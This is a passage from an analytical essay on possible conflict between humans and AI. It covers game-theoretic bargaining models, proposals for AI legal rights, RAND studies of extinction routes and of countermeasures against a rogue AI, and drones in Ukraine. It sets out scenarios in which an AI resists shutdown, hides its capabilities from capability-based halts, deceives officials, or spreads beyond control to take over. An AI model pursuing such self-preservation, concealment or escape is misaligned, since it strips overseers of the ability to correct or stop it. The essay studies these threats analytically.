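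If people keep the peace, they can get at most the entire pot, worth 1, in the first round. By the second round the AI could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting, so it would leave people at most 0.28. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.28 to people, and they attack first.

Both sides could do better by dividing the pots peacefully than by fighting early. A division that gave people 1.5 over the two rounds would leave the AI 0.5, compared with an expected 0.16 from the early war. But the AI would have to promise people half of the second pot, and people can foresee in the first round that it could get more by fighting once the second round came. An honest AI would have the same problem unless it could prove its honesty or bind itself to the promise.

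Whether people have reason to attack depends on the size of the shift. If the AI's later chance of victory were 0.6, it could leave people as much as 0.52 in the second round, so peace could be worth up to 1.52 to them and they would not need to attack. With these numbers, the bargain breaks down once the AI's later chance exceeds 0.7. Goldstein cites later work in which Fearon argues that rational parties may be able to adjust their bargains to a gradual shift, so sudden jumps are probably the most dangerous.

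Human history has plausible examples of states attacking to stop a rival from gaining power. Some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 to prevent Russia from growing relatively stronger, and Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. Goldstein expects larger shifts in power with AI. Developers can predict that systems will become more accurate with more data and computing power, and they have a financial incentive to use more. Some abilities seem to appear abruptly as systems grow. AI may also take over the work of improving AI, so that each advance speeds up the next.

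Some of the most likely subjects of negotiation would make the problem worse, because a deal would change the balance of power. An AI would immediately become weaker if it agreed to a working off-switch, and slightly stronger if people let it improve itself a little. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over the Golan Heights, high ground that gives whoever holds it an advantage in a later war.

The "war" in the two-round example might not be violent. People attack while the AI has only a one in ten chance of winning, and an attack on so weak an opponent might amount to switching it off or cancelling its successor. Mohseni analyses that choice directly. In his model, people can halt the move to more capable and independent AI, and they sometimes do so even though going ahead on agreed terms would benefit both sides. The waste is the same as in Goldstein's model, but it need not involve violence.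 The risk of a real war is greatest when a machine is already strong enough to resist a shutdown and people still think they can force one.

### Why a small war might become a total one

Goldstein's remaining cause of war concerns how far a conflict escalates more than how it starts. Two enemies can both prefer a limited war to a total one and still end up fighting a total one, because neither wants to show restraint alone. He models this as a stag hunt game. In each cell, the AI's payoff comes first and the humans' second.

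| | People fight a total war | People fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **AI fights a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **AI fights a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both escalate. Neither gains by escalating when the other holds back, and a side that holds back alone gets nothing. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

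The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies form such expectations with the help of focal points, solutions that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to notice them. People who have to choose the same positive number without consulting each other tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point. During the Korean War, China and the United States confined their fighting to Korea and did not try to conquer each other's territory.

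Many focal points depend on symmetry. An army that spares enemy civilians hopes the enemy will spare its own, but AI systems may have no civilians, since any of them could join the fighting. They may have no cities or territory, and their computers may be in human cities, where attacking them would kill people. The line between biological and conventional weapons protects people but is of little use to AI systems. Goldstein fears that without comparable things to spare, even enemies who wanted a limited war would not know where its limits were.

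Goldstein probably overstates how little an AI would have to lose. Software runs on chips, and many chips are in buildings that can be located and need electricity. A system that kept copies of itself in many places could survive losing one of those buildings, but not all of them. Goldstein himself suggests a deal that relies on this vulnerability, based on an idea the physicist Leo Szilard put forward in 1955. Each side would publish in advance a list of what it would destroy in response to each attack, so that if the AI attacked a particular human city, it would lose a particular cluster of computers.

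### What 2026 shows about the premises

Goldstein's premise that AI is hard to measure has held up well. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that could not be reconciled, and it did not regard the figures as robust. If a specialist group cannot settle how long a task a model can handle, estimates of its chances in a war would be much less reliable. For disagreement about those chances to lead to war, both sides would still have to be optimistic, and METR's difficulties do not show that either would be.

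There is also some evidence of sudden jumps in AI capability. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5 per cent. In September the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, had scored 62.7 per cent on the harness it uses for like-for-like comparisons. A harness is the software that presents the puzzles to a model and carries out its moves. The same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a different harness that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. The rise over six months fits Goldstein's account of power shifts, and the gap between the two September scores is further evidence that AI capability is difficult to measure.

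A jump in test scores can exaggerate how much an AI has improved. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many abrupt gains come from how researchers score the tests. If a model gradually improves at each step of a ten-step problem, a test that gives credit only for complete solutions may show no progress for years and then a leap. That leap might still matter in a war if winning also required getting every step right. But puzzle scores don't measure the chance of victory, since an AI could solve every puzzle in a test without gaining any soldiers or power stations.

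The best figures on AI that improves AI come from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In September 2026 it reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and humans still supervised the work. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development. One would expect these results if machines were doing a growing share of the research while something else, such as computing power or human decisions, still limited its speed. So far the pace falls short of the self-feeding acceleration that would make Goldstein's power shift most dangerous.

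### Goldstein's remedies

Each cause of war in Goldstein's model suggests a way to prevent it. To reduce disagreement about who would win, he wants better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include AI. He also proposes designing AIs that analyse data much as people do. These measures would help only if neither side could easily cheat. Mohseni warns that any rule to halt AI based on capability alone gives capable systems a reason to hide what they can do.

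To prevent power shifts, Goldstein would limit how fast AI capabilities grow and how far AI systems can improve other AI systems. In the two-round example, a cap that kept the AI's later chance of victory below 0.7 would remove the motive for an early attack. This remedy follows most directly from the model, but it also has to overcome the competition Butler's professor described, because each company or state would gain by exceeding the cap while its rivals respected it.

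Goldstein suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica. A border would be an obvious place for a war to stop, and the AIs would have something to lose. But the territory would also give them a base beyond human control, which might cause the shift in power that a cap is meant to prevent. He also suggests giving AIs physical or even partly biological bodies, because a machine with a body would have more reason to respect limits on weapons.

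Some of Goldstein's proposals conflict. He thinks AIs with very different designs would find it harder to unite against people, and he would like AIs to feel loyal to existing human states. But a peace treaty needs a party that can represent the AIs and make them keep it. An AI government would do both, but it would also make the AIs a more formidable enemy.

Goldstein also recommends giving AIs political rights, either as citizens of existing democracies or in a democratic AI state. He relies on the finding that democracies almost never fight each other. That finding is based on human electorates, whose members pay for wars and may die in them, and it is hard to know whether it would hold for voters who can be copied. A country that let such AIs vote would also have to decide how many votes a thousand identical copies should have.

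### Peace through contracts

Goldstein has developed trade more fully than any other remedy, working with Peter Salib, a legal scholar at the University of Houston. They start from current law, which treats AI systems as property. The owner of an AGI with unwanted goals has strong reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts would back the owner. The AGI therefore has reason to disable anyone who might help shut it down, which could mean all of humanity. They describe the choice with these payoffs, the AI's first and the humans' second.

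| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, getting 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving one another alone. Threats of punishment don't deter an AI that already expects to be destroyed, because it has nothing further to lose.

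Salib and Goldstein first consider a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, which people worried about AI suffering tend to favour. Such a right could keep the peace if it made obedience worth 1,500 to the AI and still left people 3,500 from its labour. The AI would then prefer obeying to fighting, and people would prefer using it to ignoring it. But if a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to share, because people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey, leaving them less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. Every gain for the AI under this scheme is a loss for people, so the AI would have reason to expect them to withdraw the right later.

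Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. They admit that a contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach there might be no court left to hear the case. They place their hope in ordinary deals, such as an AI inventing a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. If each deal brings each side 3 units, then after 1,667 deals both have earned 5,001, which is more than either could gain from a successful attack, and from then on war would mean giving up a better source of income.

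This calculation values a deal in the distant future the same as a deal today. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later deals would generally just mean that more were needed, but this is too optimistic. If each deal is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, the value of trading for ever is 3 divided by 0.001, or 3,000, so no number of deals will reach 5,000. Fear that the other side may attack first has the same effect as discounting. With these payoffs, trade can compete only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per deal. A discount that low might be realistic if people and AIs made millions of deals a day, but not if they made a few large ones while watching each other nervously.

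Even if both sides would gain more from trade than from war, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, since a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too. The contracts therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to cooperate only if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein accept this and argue that granting AIs legal rights publicly would also help here, by signaling that people intended to cooperate.

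Evidence from human societies moderately supports the idea that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review that Salib and Goldstein cite found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. Yet Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. In all these cases, both sides were also human, and neither could make the other's labour worthless.

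Salib and Goldstein would limit these rights by not letting AIs improve themselves, reproduce or keep their activities private, because each of these freedoms could shift the balance of power or hide a shift from people. They make no firm recommendation on whether AIs should vote, though Goldstein's own paper lists political participation among the ways to peace.

### When the stronger side stops needing the weaker

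Goldstein's model and the case for contracts both assume that AI has something to lose by fighting, which might not be true of a far stronger machine. If it were almost certain to win and the war would destroy almost nothing, *p* would be close to 1 and *d* close to 0. A deal would still be possible, but the bargaining range would be very narrow and any deal within it would give the machine nearly everything. With a 0.99 chance of victory for the machine and a war that destroyed one per cent of the pot, people could expect about 0.01 from fighting and at most 0.02 from peace.

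Mohseni turns this into a general objection to relying on mutual advantage. Bargaining guarantees each side what it would get if talks failed, which for people could be far less than they had before AI existed. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as before only while they have leverage over it, either because it depends on what they supply or because they can do it serious harm. Suppose people need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before, and the AI would lose only a tenth of its output without their help. They would then have to be able to destroy more than another tenth of what it could produce. The threat would have to grow as the AI's output grew.

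Salib and Goldstein agree that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to trade or keep the peace, but they think such an AI is a long way off. They cite comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by handing over the tasks where their advantage is smallest. An AI that could be designing fusion reactors might pay people to maintain its servers, just as a surgeon who types quickly still employs a typist. The more valuable the AI's time became, the more it would gain from delegating.

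However, a typist is worth hiring only if she costs less than her work is worth. Salib and Goldstein concede that trade could end if people and AI needed the same scarce resource, such as energy, because the AI might then benefit from letting people starve and using their share. Mohseni adds that people must supply something worth more than the resources they need in order to be as well off as before. He points to horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers collapsed once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, even though farmers were not hostile to the animals.

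Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, is more hopeful about the same independence. He concludes that a machine that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get everything it wants without using what people have. Whether such an AI is likely again depends on its goal. An AI with a modest goal could leave people alone, but one that could always use more land and energy would compete with people for both, even if only by outbidding them.

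Rights could also speed up an AI's rise to power, since an AI that may own property can get rich and spend its money on computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein answer that rights would do harm only if an AI started out with moderate power and used its rights to become so strong that it no longer feared a war or gained from trade. Without rights, they argue, such an AI would have attacked anyway, so at worst its rights delay the conflict.

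The strength of that answer depends on their starting model, a prisoner's dilemma in which war is practically certain unless the law changes. They acknowledge that they could also have started with a stag hunt, in which case peace might have held without any rights for AIs. Delay is also harmful when one side is gaining strength. In the two-round example, people would have a 0.9 chance of winning an early war but only a 0.1 chance of winning a late one.

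Salib and Goldstein therefore want AIs to have duties as well as rights. AIs would not be allowed to increase their own capabilities without human oversight, and they would have to disclose how they used their computing power and stay out of weapons and politics. A court would base the penalty for a breach on how much it had helped the AI escape control, even if nobody had yet been harmed. They also suggest that people could preserve the balance by becoming more capable themselves.

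## RAND's studies of AI-caused extinction and of stopping a rogue AI

Goldstein's model takes the machines' chance of winning a war as given. Two 2025 publications from RAND, an American think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy, examine some of what that chance depends on. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon worked out what an AI would have to do to kill every human. In a shorter paper, Vermeer then considered how governments could fight a rogue AI, one that acts outside human control, after it had spread around the world. He concludes that an AI would find it very hard to kill everyone, but that stopping a rogue AI that had spread this far would also be very hard. These conclusions are compatible, because an AI much too weak to exterminate humanity could still be too widespread to remove.

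### Three routes to extinction

Vermeer's team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to refute it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that people seemed too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for a machine to kill them all with any tools it might have. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent, but the team doubted that such figures help governments and worked through scenarios instead. They considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

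RAND researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, people are too widely spread for the explosions to reach everyone. Fires in the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Some people would probably survive the nuclear winter and could start again.

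*RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025), which quotes the RAND report at length, describes several ways an AI could help to start a nuclear war. A government might give the AI a part in launch decisions, the AI might deceive officials with propaganda or false sensor data, or it might take control of the weapons without permission. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) points out that the RAND team regards deception and unauthorised control as serious risks.

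RAND found disease harder to dismiss as an extinction risk. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. For so few to remain, fewer than one person in a million would have to survive. The team still judged that engineered disease could probably kill nearly everyone. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they understood what was happening, because an AI would have to reach them or kill them by other means. RAND could not determine whether engineered disease was a likely extinction risk and did not rule it out.

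The threshold of a few thousand survivors may be too low for humanity to recover. People scattered over several continents would have to find each other before they could rebuild anything, and according to the RAND report, a small remnant would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. An attacker could also combine the routes, so that no single one had to kill everyone.

Ordinary climate change would not wipe out humanity either, even if an AI accelerated it, since people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Scientific American, a few hundred million tonnes would be enough, which is less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year. No part of the earth would remain habitable, so people could not escape by moving. Vermeer and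 his colleagues call this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, though they admit it is unclear what an AI would contribute.

Production on that scale would be hard to keep secret. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a gas banned by an international treaty, had unexpectedly risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. Making 300 million tonnes of gas over a century would mean making 3 million tonnes a year, and if half a per cent of that leaked from the factories and stores, the leak would be about as conspicuous. However, the CFC-11 emissions had begun to rise around 2012, years before the paper reported the increase.

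Vermeer's summary, that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, fairly reflects these findings, but they did not fully support the hypothesis. The method is also better at showing that something is possible than that it is impossible. One workable scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one among three routes does not rule out routes that nobody has considered.

### Whether machines could manage without people

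According to the RAND team, an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes. It would have to have extinction as its objective, gain control of key physical systems such as chemical plants, and persuade or deceive people into helping while it hid its actions. It would also have to survive without people to maintain it, because society would collapse long before the last people died and the AI would still have to hunt for survivors. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without intending to.

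Machines are furthest from being able to survive without human maintainers. According to the RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" if a pandemic killed enough people. Miners, engineers, lorry drivers and grid operators keep the servers running, and these workers depend on the people who feed them. Butler's professor made the same point about steam engines, which depended on stokers.

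The shutdown would be gradual, however, and chips would probably outlast the electricity supply. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that unexpected faults had interrupted a training run on 16,384 chips 419 times in 54 days. Faulty processors and their memory caused about 220 of these. If each of those 220 faults had permanently destroyed a chip, about 9 per cent of the chips would fail in a year at that rate, and half would still work after seven years. Coal and gas power stations would stop as soon as fuel deliveries did. Solar panels can run for years with little maintenance, so an AI that had prepared for the collapse might keep a few sites running.

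On the day it attacked, an AI would therefore need only enough robots, spare parts and electricity to build a complete machine economy before its chips wore out. Replacing the chips might well be the slowest job. TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of chips, took about three and a half years to bring its first Arizona factory from the start of construction to volume production, even with human builders and an existing network of suppliers.

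How fast robots could build more robots depends on how much work goes into each one, including its share of the work on mines, factories and power stations. If that work totals *W* years of one robot's labour, and every robot spends all its time building, the number of robots grows continuously at a rate of 1/*W* a year and doubles every 0.69 × *W* years. The doubling time is about eight months if *W* is 1 and about three and a half years if *W* is 5.

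Humanoid makers were on course to ship about 50,000 robots in 2026 at the pace of the first nine months. Those robots can't do everything a human worker can, but if they could, reaching a billion such workers would take a little over fourteen doublings, or ten years with the shorter doubling time and about fifty with the longer one. A machine economy may need far fewer than a billion, since it would not have to grow food or run schools, but nobody knows the minimum.

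Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, are among those who expect fast growth. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), they suggest that fully automated factories could at first double the number of robots in about a year, and that the doubling time would shrink as the technology improved. Before factories are fully automated, they expect AI to raise output by directing human workers. They think machines might eventually build on the scale of molecules, which would make growth faster still.

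These estimates assume that robots can already replace people in every job the process needs, which is the hardest part to achieve. If robots could do 95 per cent of the work in a mine or a chip factory, its output would still depend on how many people could do the remaining 5 per cent. Growth would also slow if ore, land or permits ran short. These limits make a sudden shift to a self-sufficient machine economy unlikely, though a gradual one remains possible. They also mean that people would probably build most of it themselves, as Butler expected, and would be able to notice it developing.

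### Winning without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, objects that RAND set the wrong threshold, because an AI could take control without first killing everyone. Conquerors rarely kill all the people they want to rule. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands then surrendered. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked over whatever it did next, including causing extinction. It could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides.

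The ratio of deaths to inhabitants doesn't explain why the bombing worked. Germany had an army in the country that could occupy it, and the Dutch could expect most of the population to survive the occupation. An AI without robots would need human collaborators to enforce its orders, and people who thought it meant to kill them all would have little reason to surrender. But the Observatory's main point still holds. RAND's figures on warheads and survivors show how hard it is to kill the last few thousand people, and humanity could lose a war long before then.

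Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave an early version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He assumed only that AI systems had reached roughly human ability, not that they were far cleverer than people. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever had trained the first such AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. For example, if training took 10³⁰ operations and each copy needed 10¹⁴ a second, a copy would use about 3 × 10²¹ operations in a year, so 10³⁰ operations would be enough to run some 300 million copies for that year. Karnofsky argued that if these copies wanted to overthrow humanity, they would be like a hostile nation with a population of that size.

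The number depends heavily on the assumptions. If training took only 10²⁷ operations and running a copy took the same amount of computation as before, the computers could run about 300,000 copies, closer to the population of a town than of a nation. Software can make up for small numbers by working faster than people and without rest, and a skill one copy learns can be given to all the others. But all the copies would still be running in buildings where somebody else could cut the power.

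Karnofsky answers that the copies would look for computers out of their owners' reach and for human helpers. Ord also thinks an AI could win people over. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* explains that current models already run in several data centres at once, so spreading out would not be much of a change. But the early stages would have to stay secret, because a few hundred stolen servers and some hired helpers could not survive a determined police operation.

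Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California are far more certain of the outcome. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence would find methods that people cannot foresee. They compare the contest to a game against a strong chess program, in which a beginner can't predict the moves but can predict who will win. In their fictional scenario, the AI still needs people to run its infrastructure, so it weakens them with a disease and takes over more of their work until machines can replace them. They accept that machines depend on human labour but think this would only delay the outcome.

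The chess comparison relies on both sides starting with equal pieces. Even the best program would lose to a competent player if it had only a king and a few pawns. The dispute is over whether superior planning can make up for having no factories, soldiers or power stations, and the comparison doesn't resolve it. In the online discussion of the Observatory's reply, one commenter complains that a rogue AI would have only a limited set of tools and that the critics should name a strategy RAND missed. The critics answer that a human list of strategies is a poor guide to what a superior mind would find. The argument tends to stall here because both points are reasonable.

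Vermeer and his critics also disagree about whether extinction requires intent. RAND concludes that extinction is plausible only if someone deliberately seeks it. According to *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, a superintelligence could make the earth uninhabitable as a side effect, for example by capturing all the sun's energy or by covering the land with data centres and factories whose waste heat would scorch it. Humans could not adapt to that. RAND's conclusion holds for an AI that has to rely on today's industry, because a catastrophe on that scale would then take deliberate, hidden effort. The side-effect argument applies to an AI that already has a vast and growing industry of its own.

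Much therefore depends on how long machines would need people. If robots take decades to replace human labour, an AI that attacked early would cut off its own supply of electricity and parts, and people would have time to notice a machine economy growing around them. If it takes a year or two, people may have only a short time to intervene. The other large disagreement is about how far intelligence can substitute for physical resources. Those who think a highly intelligent AI could always find people to do its work will not be reassured by a shortage of robots.

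Both sides have in mind AI far more capable than present systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report finds that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some recent AI agents have acted maliciously on their own, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that agents can already break into real systems.

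Vermeer does not think the remaining risk justifies halting AI development, because people would give up benefits they care about to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve surveillance for pandemics and invest in AI safety research. The first three would be worth doing even if AI did not exist. They would make extinction harder to cause but would do much less to stop an AI from taking control by bribery, fraud or persuasion.

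### A nuclear explosion in space

People would have to identify the attacker before they could fight back. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials advising the president on a worldwide cyberattack. They did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second turn, about a week later in game time, and they never learned the agents' motives. One of the main lessons was the need to attribute the attack correctly, since other countries' reactions would depend on the attribution.

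*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) supposes a later and worse situation, in which an AI is spreading around the world, threatens an imminent catastrophe and may be able to function without human maintainers. It considers only measures with global reach that the United States could take quickly and alone. This excludes cutting the power to particular data centres and trying to deter or persuade the AI. Vermeer told Vox that people discussing such scenarios "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities", and his paper evaluates three of them.

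The most drastic option is to set off nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and circuits below. In July 1962, a US test called Starfish Prime, about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, produced a mild version of the effect that put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. A conductor one centimetre long then picks up 500 volts, which can destroy small components attached to it, and longer wires pick up more.

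Buildings offer substantial protection. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to a tenth, so the same conductor would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Vermeer expects the large computing centres that would be the main targets to have considerable shielding. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity. Only setting off a pulse would show how much damage it does in practice.

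Covering enough ground would also take many warheads. A single explosion less than 100 kilometres up affects more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 of those. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out, because each disturbs the upper atmosphere, which must recover before the next. A system that survived the early pulses would have some warning of the later ones.

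The pulse might harm people more than the AI. A slower part of it could wreck the electricity grid, on which hospitals, water supplies and food distribution depend. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, it could survive, and people would have crippled the computers and communications they needed to fight it. To other nuclear powers, the attack would look exactly like a first strike, and they might retaliate. In Goldstein's terms, the attack would greatly increase the share of resources that war destroys without reliably improving humanity's chance of winning.

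Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable at all. It is most likely to work against an AI in a few known places, where cutting the power would be much simpler.

### Switching off the internet

The aim of a global internet shutdown would be to stop a rogue AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its existing copies. The internet has no main switch, since its designers built it to route traffic around damage. Vermeer looks at three partial substitutes.

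One option is to attack the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to share information about which addresses they can reach. A small group of large companies, the Tier 1 providers, own the internet's backbone. If they all withdrew their routes at the same time, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, there is no published list of them, and automatic monitoring might restore the routes. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

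Control of the domain name system is more concentrated. The system translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use, and it rests on 13 root servers with almost 2,000 copies around the world. Twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. If the root servers went down, other computers could use stored records for a while, but most lookups would probably fail after a day. But names exist for people's convenience, and an AI could keep a list of numerical addresses, so a shutdown could leave it connected while cutting off most human users.

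Disconnecting cables would affect people as well as machines. Undersea cables reportedly carry more than 99 per cent of the internet traffic between continents, and a few large exchange points, where networks connect to each other, handle a disproportionate share of the rest. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and the private networks of large companies, and Vermeer thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect everything in time.

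All three methods would at best contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete every copy, without the internet to help organise the search. The shutdown would also disrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control, industrial plants and armed forces, and the harm would grow every day. An AI that could wait on isolated computers would lose much less from a month-long shutdown than a city would. A brief shutdown early on, while there are few copies and somebody has a way to remove them, makes more sense than a long one.

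### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other options, though it is also the most speculative. One proposal, which builds on an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, is to release "digital vermin". These programs would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would have to break into computers, including ones the rogue AI was defending, and change themselves faster than it could learn to remove them.

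Such programs would be the feral AI that Boudry and Friederich fear. A built-in off-switch would let people remove them after the war, but the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it. Even if it didn't, selection would favour any vermin whose switch had stopped working, and these might still fill people's computers after the rogue AI was defeated.

The alternative is a hunter AI that finds and deletes copies of the rogue AI. It would disrupt ordinary life far less than a pulse or a shutdown, but it would need to be as capable as the rogue AI while staying under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible, because every restriction that keeps the hunter obedient could slow it down against an unrestricted opponent. However, the hunter could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI would have to gather stolen computing capacity on scattered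 machines and defend it. How much this would help the hunter depends on whether more computing power reliably makes an AI better at such a fight.

A hunter would also give people an ally stronger than themselves. This is close to Boudry's hope for domesticated AI, and it too depends on the ally staying loyal. A hunter built from the same model as the rogue AI, or trained by the same methods, might share whatever flaw made that AI go rogue.

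Vermeer suggests using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown to limit the spread of any surviving copies, and the pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because the AI tools can't reach copies across a broken network, and a pulse strong enough to destroy the rogue AI's computers could also destroy the computers the tools run on.

He doubts that even all the measures together would be enough. They look so poor partly because he considers only what one government could do alone at short notice. If countries had agreed beforehand on who would disconnect what, and on how to tell each other that a launch was not an attack, they could respond locally and with less damage. They would also have more options while the AI was still in only a few places, so detecting it early is more useful than any of the weapons in the paper.

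Another approach is to make society harder to attack. A different RAND paper is optimistic that people can design practical safeguards to protect American infrastructure from a future superintelligence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* is less confident but makes a good case for the attempt. Defences that stopped a superintelligence from doing harm would work whether it was pursuing its own goals or those of a criminal, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power. Making an AI obey its owner would not protect people from a dangerous owner. Some of the work would be useful even if no AI ever went rogue, since human hackers already attack power stations and waterworks.

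## Ground robots and drones in the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of how soldiers and armed machines fare against each other, although it is not strictly a human-robot war, because people command the machines on both sides. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both armies have sent drones, and later ground robots, against people trying to destroy them. Ukrainian officials say unmanned systems now destroy more than 80 per cent of enemy targets, according to Newsmax's *Zelenskyy: Robots, Drones Seized Russian Post Without Troops* (2026).

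Flying drones do most of that killing. The typical ground robot looks like a flatbed trolley on caterpillar tracks, and it carries supplies forward and wounded soldiers back. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that supply and evacuation make up about 95 per cent of ground-robot tasks in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, and combat only 2 per cent. Ukrainian forces recorded 31,398 ground-robot supply and evacuation missions in October 2026, about a thousand a day, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*.

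The 3rd Assault Brigade also says that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations, while UA.News reports that they carry out no more than 0.3 per cent of all medical evacuations. The two sources may be counting different journeys, but the gap suggests that this brigade, which features in most of the famous robot actions, is not typical of the army.

### Robots in combat

In December 2024 the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, without infantry. According to the Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*, the brigade's spokesman said it had used dozens of machines, including small explosive drones and ground robots with machine guns, while surveillance drones watched from above. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment,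 December 20, 2024* (2024) relays the spokesman's claim that the attack destroyed the positions, without an exact date or details of what the machines destroyed.

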